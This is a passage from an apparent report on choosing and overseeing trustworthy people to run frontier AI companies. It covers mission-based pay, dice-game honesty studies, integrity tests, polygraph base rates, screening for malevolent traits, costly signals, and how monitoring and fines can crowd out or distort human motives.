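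Suppose careful work costs a researcher the equivalent of 10,000 in extra effort and raises a project's chance of success by 20 percentage points. Someone who cares only about money will need a bonus of at least 50,000 for success, since 20% of 50,000 is 10,000. A researcher who values success itself at 30,000 will need a bonus of only 20,000. Employers with a mission and people who share it therefore both gain from working together.

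The mission in this theory need not be public-spirited. A researcher who wants to build the first superhuman machine would be an excellent match for a company with the same ambition, and would work long hours for a modest bonus, but this match does not protect the public. The theory also assumes that employers and workers can recognise what each other cares about. That is reasonable for a religious school hiring believers, but less so when applicants know that an employer wants to hear about safety.

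Besley and Ghatak concluded that employers should hire people who share their aims. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) argue that investors sometimes do better with a manager whose aims differ from their own. In their model, a manager divides a single resource, such as money or staff time, between two activities, called profits and impact. Only the manager knows how productive each activity would be. The board can tie pay to a measure of each activity but not to its true output, and the measure of impact is the worse of the two. The board and the manager each have a preferred division of the resource, and each is worse off when the actual division differs from the one they prefer.

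Because profits are easier to measure than impact, it makes sense to reward them more strongly. But this draws resources away from impact, for the reasons Holmström and Milgrom give. A larger reward for impact would only encourage the manager to improve the measure instead of the impact. A smaller reward for profits would make the manager less likely to act on what they know about profitable opportunities. So the board keeps the profit bonus and appoints someone who cares about impact more than the board does. If the board of an AI company wanted 20% of its computers to go to safety research, a manager who shared that goal might be tempted by the bonus to cut this to 10%, while a manager who thought 30% was right might end up at 20%.

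Chaigneau and colleagues use this to defend companies that announce a social purpose but pay their executives almost entirely for the share price, which critics call greenwashing. They argue that such pay could be sensible because the executives already value impact, and the pay keeps them from pursuing it too far. But a company with no interest in impact would choose the same pay, so an outsider would need to know what the executives value to tell the two kinds of company apart.

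Chaigneau and Sahuguet's result holds only when the manager has private information and the performance measures are partly reliable. Otherwise, according to an earlier version of their theory, the board should appoint a manager who shares its preferences. The theory also does not protect the public, because the board acts for investors. It wants a manager whose bias brings the company back to the investors' preferred mix, even if that mix includes very little safety. A bias towards a badly measured goal also need not be altruistic. Chaigneau and Sahuguet mention Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as leaders whom people see as putting technological ambition ahead of shareholder value.

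The board also has to know a candidate's bias. In one extension of the theory, managers signal their preferences through acts that require sacrifice, such as charitable donations, volunteering and decisions in earlier jobs. These acts are informative but not always accurate. When companies that measure impact badly compete for impact-minded managers, candidates may exaggerate how much they care about impact, and a board that took a large donation at face value could overestimate a candidate's public spirit. In other conditions, candidates understate how much they care.

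### Who applies

An organisation can only select from the people who want to work for it. To test whether honest people want public jobs, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang, in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), asked more than 600 students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, with higher numbers earning more money. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but more than a third reported totals so high that honest rolling would produce them only about 1% of the time. The students who appeared to cheat were about 6% more likely to want a government job, and choosing the most able applicants would not have made the pool more honest. Hanna and Wang also gave the task to government nurses, and those with suspicious totals were more likely to skip work, so the task seems to reflect behaviour outside the experiment.

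Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), they ran a similar dice game with more than 800 students of subjects that often lead to public-sector jobs, such as law, economics and political science. The more honest students were more likely to want such jobs.

The most likely reason for the difference is that government jobs are more lucrative than the alternatives in India but not in Denmark. A government job in India can offer security, relatively good pay and, in some posts, bribes. Danish officials have few chances to take bribes, and a lawyer or economist can earn more in a private firm. Barfort and colleagues found that dishonest students cared more about pay and preferred private jobs for that reason. They concluded that higher public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates. Other differences between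 the countries could also matter, and both studies recorded which jobs students wanted, not which jobs they later took. But if this explanation is right, a frontier AI company that pays exceptionally well should expect to attract more than its share of dishonest applicants, whatever its stated mission.

An experiment in Mexico gives some reason to doubt that high pay drives out good motives. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a government drive to recruit community development workers. The drive advertised a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others, assigned at random. The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests, had earned more in earlier jobs, and scored at least as well on a questionnaire about motivation for public service. People offered the job at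 the higher salary were also about 15 percentage points more likely to accept it.

This does not flatly contradict the Danish finding, since someone can care about public service and still cheat at dice. The two studies also measured different things. The Mexican applicants answered questions about their own motives while trying to get a job, whereas the Danish students could make money by lying and many did not. An advantage of the Mexican experiment is that salaries were set at random, so only pay should differ between the two groups of sites.

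When the Zambian government was recruiting community health workers, Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues varied the job advertisement instead of the pay. Posters in half of 48 districts emphasised career prospects, and those in the other half emphasised service to the community. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020) reports that the career posters attracted less public-spirited applicants on average, but that the difference came from the weaker candidates, whom the recruiters mostly turned away. The strongest candidates attracted by the career posters were as public-spirited as those who had responded to the community posters, and more talented.

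All the recruits went on to have the same job and prospects, so differences in their work came from who they were. Those recruited with career posters visited 29% more households, and the share of underweight children in their areas fell by about 25%. The average applicant therefore matters less than the people an organisation hires, if it selects well. But these recruiters could look for talent, which is easier to observe than honesty. In a review of research on political selection, Dal Bó and Finan judge that some important predictions remain untested and that there is not yet enough evidence for a consensus on others.

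Organisations can also sort people by motive after hiring them. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, modelled government agencies that employ "zealots", who care about policy as well as pay, and "slackers", who care only about pay. The agency can't tell them apart or write a contract for good work, but it can set salaries and promotion standards. If the skills needed for promotion are of little use elsewhere, the agency can make promotion demanding enough that only zealots pursue it. If private employers want those skills, both types will train for promotion, and the agency has to set managers' pay so that slackers leave for the private sector and zealots stay.

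In 2011, 8.7% of staff left the US Treasury office that examines banks, compared with 4.6% at the Treasury office that manages the public debt. Bank examiners have skills that banks will pay for, so the difference fits the model's prediction that people leave more often when they have valuable skills to sell. The figures don't show which staff were zealots.

A government agency that employs AI experts could try to sort them this way. The method would work much less well in a leading AI company, where slackers have no better-paid job to leave for, so low turnover is poor evidence of devotion to the mission. A zealot in this model also wants particular policies to succeed, and the agency head may want different ones. Cameron and colleagues find that even well-designed personnel policies leave a trade-off between political control and expertise, because staff have less reason to become experts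 when their superiors interfere more.

### When good traits protect a poor performer

Choosing people for their good qualities can make them harder to remove. Schnakenberg (2019), in *Candidate traits in elections*, modelled two elections in which voters can see traits, such as job qualifications, that partly predict what a politician will be like. These traits help voters choose, but voters cannot commit to removing a politician who has good traits and produces bad results, so that politician has less reason to perform well. It can even make sense for voters to pick the candidate they think less likely to be competent, because they will be more willing to vote that candidate out.

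Suppose a board considers its chief executive 80% likely to have good motives, perhaps because of past sacrifices for a principle, and a replacement 50% likely. Suppose also that well-meaning executives have a serious safety failure in 10% of years and opportunists in 20%. After one failure, the chance that this executive has good motives falls to 67%, so the board is better off keeping them. After a second, it falls to 50%, and the board has no reason to prefer either person. Only a third failure makes the replacement look better, whereas an ordinary newcomer would lose the job after one. A good reputation can therefore protect an opportunist from dismissal through two serious failures.

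Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, offer a partly reassuring reply. They model a long series of voters, who care only about the present, and politicians, who can stay in office indefinitely. Good politicians always work hard, while opportunists do so only if it helps them keep their jobs. Performance depends partly on luck, so no single result proves that a politician has shirked. Voters can replace any politician at a small loss to themselves, but cannot reward or punish politicians in any other way.

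In some conditions, fear of removal cannot keep opportunists working hard all the time, perhaps because hard work is too burdensome for them or because performance is too hard to observe. Kartik and colleagues prove that voters then always end up with a good politician, whom they keep forever, because opportunists eventually produce records so poor that even an unpromising newcomer looks better. Loose monitoring is again useful here, because people reveal what they are like when nobody can fully control them. Where the threat of removal is strong enough to make opportunists work hard, they may do so permanently. But voters and politicians can also settle into a bad pattern in which opportunists return to office from time to time and shirk, and voters sometimes dismiss politicians who have good reputations.

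The same reasoning applies to boards and chief executives, but its assumptions fit AI companies badly. A founder who controls the board may be almost impossible to replace. The theory also sets no limit on how long it takes to find a good leader, and assumes that a bad one never prevents voters from trying again. If a single bad launch could cause irreversible harm, a board can't safely wait for a series of failures to expose an opportunist.

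A more practical reply is to stop relying on dismissal. The board in the example forgives two failures because dismissing the executive would mean losing someone who is probably good. It would lose much less by withholding a bonus or blocking a launch, since it could keep the executive, so these threats are more believable than a threat of dismissal. But a bonus matters little to someone already rich, and a board that trusts its chief executive may be slow to block anything.

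## Testing an individual's values and intentions

A board that is 80% sure of its chief executive's motives could have reached that figure by interviewing the person, talking to former colleagues, commissioning a background check, using a questionnaire or a lie detector, or looking at what the person had given up for a principle.

To justify that much confidence, a test would have to establish what the person wants now and whether they would still want it after becoming rich or powerful. It would also have to predict what they would do in a situation they had never faced. Suppose a young researcher turns down a bribe of 10,000. The board wants to know what this person will do 15 years later, as a chief executive with shares worth 500 million, when the safety team asks to delay a launch by six months. Nobody has seen them in that position, so the board needs a theory for predicting that decision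 from the refused bribe.

Security agencies have a similar problem. They may ask applicants about illegal drug use to help judge whether they would leak secrets, although these are quite different acts. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detector tests for the US government, found no plausible theory linking such acts.

### Interviews, references and background checks

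Psychologists rate hiring methods by their validity, which is the correlation between people's scores and how they do at work. A validity of 0 means that the scores carry no information, and 1 means that they predict perfectly. Validities between 0 and 1 can sound better than they are. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, a candidate who scores in the top half has a 63% chance of being in the better-behaved half when the validity is 0.4, and a 56% chance when it is 0.2. A candidate picked at random has a 50% chance.

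Structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same questions, predict overall job performance better than unstructured ones, which are closer to ordinary conversation. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the validity of structured interviews at 0.42, the highest of any method it compares, and that of unstructured interviews at 0.19. But an interview that picks out good engineers may be no use for picking out honest ones. There was also not yet enough evidence for the paper to judge newer methods, such as software that scores essays and recorded video interviews.

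Former colleagues have seen the candidate over a longer period. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) suggests that their accounts are harder to manipulate than a candidate's own, but notes that a ruthless person may have charmed some colleagues and could bribe others to lie. People who still work for a chief executive also have to worry about who will see their answers, so references are likely to be franker about someone who does not yet have much power.

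In a background investigation for a top-secret clearance, investigators interview former spouses, friends, neighbours and colleagues, and look at medical and psychiatric records. This can uncover lies and past misconduct, but it is weaker evidence of what someone will do next. Edward Snowden had a security clearance when he copied the secret documents that he gave to journalists in 2013. People still disagree about whether he acted for the public's benefit, so even a complete record of what someone did may not settle what they intended.

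Some employers use continuous vetting, which means they keep checking criminal, financial and other records after a person has started work. This partly addresses the worry that people change. It would pick up an arrest or a sudden debt, but it would probably miss a chief executive who had slowly come to care more about beating a rival than about safety, because that change wouldn't appear in the records.

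### Questionnaires about honesty

Integrity tests are questionnaires meant to predict theft, absenteeism and other misconduct at work. Some include direct questions about attitudes to dishonesty and may also cover past thefts. Others resemble ordinary personality tests and measure traits such as reliability.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 results covering about 576,000 data points and estimated that integrity tests predict supervisors' ratings of job performance with a validity of 0.41. Much of the dispute since then has been about where such results come from. An earlier report on the same project, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), says the researchers asked the publishers and developers of all 43 tests known to be in use in the United States for their data, including unpublished reports. A company that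 sells a test has little reason to keep or share studies in which the test failed.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, re-examined the evidence using only the 104 studies that met professional standards and dealt with individual behaviour at work. They found a validity of just 0.15 for job performance. The figure was 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by other researchers.

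The tests did better at predicting misconduct, with an overall validity of 0.32, but the figure varied with who reported the misconduct. It was 0.42 when workers reported their own, 0.15 when the data came from employers' records and 0.11 when other people reported it. Someone willing to admit to bad behaviour on one form will probably admit to it on another, so the 0.42 may partly reflect candour. But employers don't detect all misconduct, so their records probably make the tests look worse than they are.

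The earlier team, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* that the new analysis used only part of the available data. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), writing for the test publishers in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, said that the analysis confirmed a meaningful link between test scores and misconduct, and blamed its cautious conclusions on its limited scope.

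Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their standards. Some kinds of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high figures, up to 0.80 for those involving the polygraph.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, could not determine why the two analyses differed. They doubted that the rules for excluding studies were the reason, but neither team had documented its figures in enough detail to identify the actual cause. The more recent comparison by Sackett and colleagues gives integrity tests a validity of 0.31 for job performance, but this varies so much that in about one setting in ten it would be below 0.05, which is close to useless.

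Integrity tests therefore probably predict ordinary misconduct, but weakly. An employer hiring 500 warehouse workers could use one to reduce theft a little, but a board would learn much less from it about whether one candidate would hide a dangerous test result. Ones and colleagues suspected that the tests might work less well for complex jobs, because people in those jobs may be better at faking their answers and their dishonesty is harder to detect. Running an AI company is one of the most complex jobs, and too few people have faced the choice that worries the board for anyone to check a questionnaire against what they did.

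### Polygraphs and brain scans

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner judges from these whether the person is lying. National Research Council reviewers found 57 studies good enough for estimating its accuracy. All dealt with specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Among people not trained to beat the test, polygraph tests distinguished liars from truthful people much better than chance, though far from perfectly.

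Screening employees is harder. An examiner investigating a theft can ask about a particular file on a particular day, but a screening examiner has to ask broad questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed secrets to anyone unauthorised. Two people who have made the same small slip may understand the question differently and react differently. Physical reactions are also ambiguous, because fear of being disbelieved can look the same as fear of being caught. The Council cites evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups may react as examiners expect liars to. It also warns that people who pose a serious threat have the most reason to learn how to defeat the test.

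The Council thought that polygraph screening might still deter misconduct and prompt confessions if people believed it worked. It found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with a dummy machine they believe is real. Used this way, the polygraph holds people accountable through a bluff, and it reveals nothing about the values of anyone who doesn't confess. Officials can also believe in the test, and the Council worried that they might relax other precautions because everybody had passed. Six years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options for screening staff that ranged from expanding the programme to abolishing it.

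In 2003, the Council considered measures of brain activity promising in theory but at a very early stage, and could not say whether they would ever detect lies in practice. Althaus and Baumann still expected in 2020 that using brain measures to assess character would require substantial scientific and technical progress.

Even a perfect lie detector would leave much of the board's question unanswered. A candidate might sincerely say they would delay a launch at a cost of 1 billion, and the detector would confirm that they believed it. But their answer is a prediction, and people can be wrong about what they will do under pressures they have never felt.

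### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

When very few people have bad aims, most of those who fail a test will be innocent, even if the test is fairly accurate. The Council illustrates this with 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumes a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and says this is better than anyone should expect from a real polygraph.

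The examiners can choose how readily the test flags people. If they set it to catch about 80% of spies, it catches eight but also flags 1,598 loyal employees. If they set it to avoid flagging loyal employees, it wrongly flags only 39, but eight spies pass. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly, but clearing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that an AI company tests its 2,000 staff, four of whom have bad aims. The test catches 90% of people with bad aims and clears 95% of everybody else. On average, it will correctly flag 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 people and wrongly flag 1,996 × 0.05 = 99.8. So the company will have about 103 suspects, fewer than four of whom have bad aims.

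| Test | People tested | With bad aims | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged person has bad aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph set to catch most spies | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph set to spare loyal staff | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Test at the AI company | 2,000 | 4 | 3.6 | 99.8 | 3.5% |

A much better test would help, but most of the people it flagged would be innocent. If it caught 99% of people with bad aims and cleared 99% of the rest, it would flag about 24 people, 20 of them innocent.

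A flag is more reliable when the company is looking for something more common. If 200 of the 2,000 had at some point bent a safety rule, the original test would flag 180 of them and 90 others, so two-thirds of those flagged would be guilty. A test can therefore be quite good at finding minor rule-breakers and still be hopeless at finding the rare person who would do enormous harm.

The company could give a second test to everybody who failed the first. If the second test was equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about three of the four people with bad aims would fail both, along with only five of the others. In practice, the mistakes may well be related. Somebody who can charm an interviewer can probably charm a referee, and a person who fails one lie detector test because of nerves may fail the next one too. The Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining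 methods but found no serious studies of doing so.

Because so many of those who fail are innocent, the Council advised that if agencies use the polygraph at all, they should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. An AI company could investigate by checking what a flagged employee had copied or changed on its computers. It would then be relying on monitoring again, and using the test only to decide whose activity to check.

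### Testing one chief executive

A board that tests a single candidate avoids the problem of 100 wrongly suspected employees, but it still has to estimate how likely bad aims were before the test. The Council shows how much this estimate matters with a hypothetical polygraph that catches half of all liars. If police use it on suspects who are 50% likely to be guilty, a suspect who fails is 81% likely to be lying. In a workforce with one guilty person in 1,000, someone who fails the same test is only 0.4% likely to be lying.

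Nobody knows what share of candidates to run AI companies have bad aims. It could be higher than in the general workforce, since Althaus and Baumann suggest that ruthless people may be overrepresented among business leaders, partly because they want power so much. If the share is 10% and the board uses the AI company's test, a candidate who fails has a 67% chance of having bad aims, and one who passes has about a 1% chance.

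A board with five finalists could reasonably drop one who failed the test. It would be wrong a third of the time, but it would still have four candidates, and a bad chief executive can do far more damage than a bad junior employee. Dismissing a sitting chief executive on the same evidence would be harder to justify, because the company would lose its leader and the board would already have years of conduct to consider, which may be better evidence than the test.

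This assumes that the test catches 90% of people with bad aims. The people who get close to running a large company are likely to be unusually good at making an impression. If the test caught only 30% of those with bad aims, passing it would lower the chance of bad aims only from 10% to about 8%. The board would have no easy way to find out which figure was right, because researchers can measure how many such people a test catches only by trying it on a group known to have bad aims, and that group would leave out the people who matter most, those nobody has found out.

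### Measures of malevolence

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests that such people could not easily fake. They are concerned with a narrower group than everyone who might put profit before safety. By malevolent people they mean those who score very high on at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, or manipulating people for one's own ends with little regard for morality
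- narcissism, or an inflated sense of one's own importance
- psychopathy, which includes callousness and a lack of guilt
- sadism, or pleasure in the suffering of others.

These traits tend to go together, and most people have some of them to a small degree. Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had them to an extreme degree, and that a malevolent person in charge of a powerful AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs. They accept that their specific scenarios are speculative and that much of the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers is weak.

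Existing measures are mostly interviews and questionnaires, which an intelligent person can answer dishonestly. They may also measure the wrong thing. A widely used psychopathy checklist counts impulsiveness as well as cruelty and manipulation. But a cruel person with good self-control is probably more dangerous than an impulsive one, and less likely to end up in prison or treatment. Researchers who built a brain-scan test by comparing diagnosed psychopaths with other people would therefore train it on the less dangerous kind.

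Tests could measure responses that people cannot easily control, such as brain activity while they watch somebody in pain. However, measures that are hard to fake tend to be noisy, so they may be less informative about an individual than a questionnaire that people can fake. A scanner costs about $300,000 to $3 million, according to Althaus and Baumann. That is a lot for routine hiring but very little for choosing the head of a frontier AI company.

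If a usable measure existed, an AI company could apply it when hiring people for sensitive posts, before promotions or at regular intervals. It could reject anyone who scored above a cutoff, or treat the result as one piece of evidence among several. A small company could try the measure before a large one relied on it. Supporters of screening can also point to a review of nonprofit scandals, quoted by Clare Diane on the Effective Altruism Forum, which notes that the prevention methods studied, such as audits and internal controls, all target the organisation rather than the individual.

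A trusted test could also turn private suspicion into something people could act on. Althaus and Baumann point out that many people suspected that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were malevolent, but saying so was dangerous, and others could dismiss the accusation as slander. A low-ranking employee who distrusts a chief executive faces a milder version of the same problem. But this would work only if almost everyone accepted the test's results, and the people it identified as malevolent would have a strong motive to attack it.

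Whoever controls the test could also abuse it. Althaus and Baumann give the example of a government that falsely labels its opponents as psychopaths, and a chief executive could do the same to employees who object to a launch. To prevent this, an independent body could run the test and let other experts check its methods, but the more that body publishes, the easier it becomes to prepare for the test.

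Some people think it unfair to reject candidates for innate traits rather than for anything they have done. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for innate traits such as intelligence. This answers the general objection, but employers have plenty of evidence that intelligence tests predict performance. A test of malevolence would need comparable evidence that it predicts harmful conduct. It would also produce errors, and someone wrongly labelled malevolent would find it very hard to prove otherwise.

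On privacy, they compare the test to a security clearance, which would be too intrusive for a routine job but which people accept when the stakes are high enough. This is fairly convincing for the few people who control the release of dangerous models, but much less so for the other 1,990 employees.

A more basic limitation is that people without any of these traits also cause harm, for example by misunderstanding a risk, following a bad ideology or giving in to pressure from investors. Althaus and Baumann agree that many wars and atrocities would happen without malevolent leaders, but think it is still worth keeping such leaders out of power. That is a reasonable case for having the test, but a pass would be weak evidence of public spirit. An executive who loves their family, feels guilty about small lies and sincerely believes that humanity needs their company to win the AI race could pass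 easily, and then launch a model that should not have been released.

### What people give up

Sacrifices can be evidence that a person has good aims, as well as that they lack terrible ones. Someone who has given up shares or a powerful job for the public's benefit has done something a selfish person would normally avoid. But a selfish person may do the same thing if the reward is large enough.

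Suppose that running an AI company is worth 200 million to an opportunist, counting both the pay and the pleasure of being in charge. Giving 20 million in shares to charity would raise a candidate's chance of getting the job from 50% to 75%. The extra chance is worth 25% of 200 million, or 50 million, so the opportunist will happily give away the 20 million. In general, a sacrifice puts off opportunists only if

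cost of the sacrifice > increase in the chance of the reward × value of the reward.

Here the candidate would have to give up more than 50 million, which many well-meaning people don't have. If the position came with enormous power over everyone else, even the largest sacrifice a person could make might not be enough.

This also means sacrifices become less informative once boards start looking for them. Suppose a board thinks a candidate is 50% likely to be well-meaning, and that 60% of well-meaning people but only 10% of opportunists would make a certain gift. Learning about the gift should raise the board's estimate to 86%. If opportunists then notice that donors get the best jobs, and the share of them who make the gift rises to half, the same gift should raise the estimate only to 55%.

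The most informative choices are therefore those people made when they didn't expect anyone to reward them, or even to find out. The dice game in Bangalore tested such choices, and some police forces use a more realistic version, giving officers a chance to behave dishonestly without telling them it is a test. It would be very hard to stage a convincing opportunity to launch a dangerous model. A board could still ask how a candidate had treated an inconvenient result in an earlier, obscure job, although such records are often sparse.

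Promises to give up equity need particular care. A founder who pledges 80% of their shares when the company is worth almost nothing gives up very little. If the shares later become worth 10 billion, keeping the pledge means giving up 8 billion, a decision the founder could hardly have imagined when making it. A legally binding transfer settles the matter because the founder no longer owns the shares. A revocable pledge tests the founder only when payment is due, and until then an outsider knows only what the founder once intended.

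Giving away money is also weak evidence of whether someone wants power. A person who wants above all to decide how advanced AI turns out may care little about being rich and may readily give up shares if they keep their voting rights. A fanatic will sacrifice even more for a cause that other people would find appalling. A board has to ask what the person gave up, what they kept, and whom they thought they were helping.

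Leaving a powerful position on principle is better evidence, because someone who wants power is unlikely to give it up. Resigning can still be a calculated move if the person expects to start a rival company the next month. This test also does the public little good if everyone who passes it ends up outside the companies that matter, unless somebody later brings them back.

A chief executive can make a sacrifice without leaving by giving an independent board the power to dismiss them and letting somebody else choose its members. Someone who means to act well gives up relatively little, apart from the risk that the board makes a mistake, while an opportunist loses the freedom to do as they like, which may be why they wanted the job. This is also harder to fake than a donation because the board keeps its power after the appointment. If the chief executive ever tries to take that power back,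 the directors gain evidence about their intentions that they could not have got from an interview.

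## How control affects the motives of those controlled

A chief executive who gives an independent board the power to dismiss them has agreed to be controlled, but most people under control have not. Some of these people behave worse because they are controlled, and monitoring then achieves less than Becker's condition for deterrence implies.

Control can backfire when people take it as a sign that they are not trusted and stop doing more than they must. A penalty can also lead people to treat a duty as optional if they are willing to accept the penalty. And people who want to keep their jobs may do whatever impresses the overseer, even when they know it is the wrong decision. This last problem can arise without any change in what people care about.

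### Signs of distrust

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, had students play a game in pairs. One student, the agent, started with 120 points and could pass any number of them to the other, the principal, who received two points for each point passed. A selfish agent would pass nothing. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice open or impose a minimum.

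When the minimum was 10, agents passed 23 points on average if the principal chose not to impose it and 17.5 if the principal did. A minimum of 5 lowered the average more, from about 25 points to 12. A minimum of 20 made almost no difference, because it forced enough out of the stingy agents to make up for what the generous ones held back. Weak control was therefore worse for the principal than either no control or strict control. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

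The principal's decision to impose a minimum seems to have mattered more than the minimum itself. Agents passed considerably more when the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 than when the principal chose the same minimum. In later versions of the game, control also did less harm if it protected something the principal already owned, or if it did not single out one agent. So a legally required audit of every AI company should cause less resentment than an audit that a board orders for a single executive it suspects.

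The effect is also smaller than the original experiment suggested. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 students. Agents again tended to hold back when controlled, but usually not by enough to cancel what the principal gained from the minimum. The same students answered questions about imaginary workplaces much as participants in the original research had, so people may overestimate how badly they would react to control.

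A later meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples of workers under electronic monitoring, such as software that records what they do on their computers. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance on average, and that it slightly increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less intrusive. These findings are compatible with those of the audits in Java and Gujarat, which reduced theft and false reporting, because monitoring can stop people from doing something forbidden without making them better at their jobs.

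### When a penalty becomes a price

The best-known field experiment on fines took place at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) counted late parents for four weeks. Six of the centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. Within a few weeks, the number of late parents at those centres had roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the number stayed high. Lateness changed little at the four centres that had no fine.

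Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them think of the extra time as a service they were buying. Gneezy and Rustichini offered another explanation, which does not involve guilt. Before the fine, parents did not know what the centre would do if they were often late, and might have feared losing their place. Once the fine was introduced, they learned that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. Even a completely selfish parent would then come late more often, so the experiment does not prove that the fine damaged anyone's motives.

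A small fixed penalty can be worse than none. An AI company might charge a team's budget 50,000 for each product it launches with a safety test unfinished. A team leader who used to think of the test as compulsory now has a reason to compare 50,000 with the value of launching a week early, which could be 2 million. The company would do better to refuse to launch until the test is finished.

Incentives can also strengthen good motives, which economists call crowding in. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012) surveyed 50 experiments and found that crowding out was common but that crowding in sometimes occurred. Much depended on what people took the incentive to mean. In 2002 Ireland introduced a 15-cent tax on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by more than 90%. The tax was tiny, like the fine in Haifa, but it followed a publicity campaign about litter, and carrying a plastic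 bag soon became embarrassing.

Penalties can also reassure people who are willing to do their share but don't want others to exploit them. Mizuho Shinada and Toshio Yamagishi (2007) found that people gave more to a common fund when they knew that others faced punishment for not giving, even if they could not be punished themselves. An AI executive who wants to delay a launch but expects to lose customers to a rival might be more willing to wait if the rival were bound by the same rule.

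Incentives and people's own motives also seem to help with different aspects of work. Christopher Cerasoli and colleagues (2014) combined 183 studies with more than 200,000 participants and found that incentives better predicted how much people produced, while interest in the task better predicted quality. Quality matters more than quantity when developers look for dangerous behaviour that the standard tests miss.

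### Acting for the overseer's approval

The third problem affects even people whose motives stay intact. Gersen and Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* (2014) describes situations in which a rational principal rewards the wrong act because the principal knows too little. Its main example is a US transport secretary deciding whether to require rear-view cameras in new cars. The same calculation applies to a safety lead deciding whether an AI company should block a launch.

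In a simple example, half of all models are dangerous and half are safe. The lead can tell which, but the board cannot. Half of leads are captured by the product team and approve every model, while the other half are careful and want to make the right decision. The board doesn't know which kind of lead it has. If every lead did what they preferred, the company would make the right decision 75% of the time, because careful leads would always be right and captured leads would be right when the model was safe, which is half the time.

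A board that sees a lead block a launch would then know that the lead is careful, since captured leads never block anything. But captured leads approve all their models and careful leads approve half of theirs, so a lead who approves a launch is only one-third likely to be careful. A careful lead who badly wants to keep the job will therefore block a model they know is safe. If all careful leads do this, the company makes the right decision only 50% of the time.

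The extra mistakes are all needless delays, and no more dangerous models get through than before, so the public might not mind much. The board can even tell the two types of lead apart more easily. But a block, which used to prove that a model was dangerous, is no longer evidence about the model. A board that realizes this may start overruling its safety lead, including when the lead is right.

A board that worries about leads being too cautious can cause more harm than one that worries about leads being too willing to launch. Suppose half of models are dangerous, and half of leads are alarmists who block everything while the rest are sensible. If all leads followed their own judgement, no dangerous model would launch. Approving a model would prove that a lead was sensible, while a lead who blocked one would be two-thirds likely to be an alarmist. A sensible lead who wants to keep the job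 therefore has a reason to approve everything. If all sensible leads do this, a dangerous model launches in a quarter of cases. Boards that mainly want growth are the most likely to create this problem.

Changing one's mind can look bad too. In another of Gersen and Stephenson's examples, an official tries an unusual policy based on information that is right 80% of the time. Later information favors the old policy, so the official should return to it. But a real expert would have known the right policy from the start and would never need to reverse. Reversing would therefore show that the official is not an expert, so the official persists. An executive who sees a worrying test result after approving a model for use inside the company has the same reason to keep it in use.

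These examples show what could happen but not how often it does. Gersen and Stephenson think the problem may be quite common, but their evidence is only suggestive. For example, elected judges in some American states give harsher sentences just before an election than just after, but nobody can say for certain which sentences are right.

One remedy is to weaken accountability, perhaps by lengthening terms of office or giving the decision to someone more insulated. Another is to get a second opinion from someone with nothing to gain. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time about whether a model is dangerous. In the first example, a lead who approves a launch with the reviewer's agreement is 44% likely to be careful, up from 33%. The review reduces the temptation to block a safe model but does not eliminate it.

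Gersen and Stephenson also distinguish between publishing an official's decision, which can encourage decisions made for show, and publishing its outcome, which usually discourages them. Outcomes are hard to publish for AI launches, because a model that isn't released may never provide evidence of whether it was safe.

### The case for less monitoring

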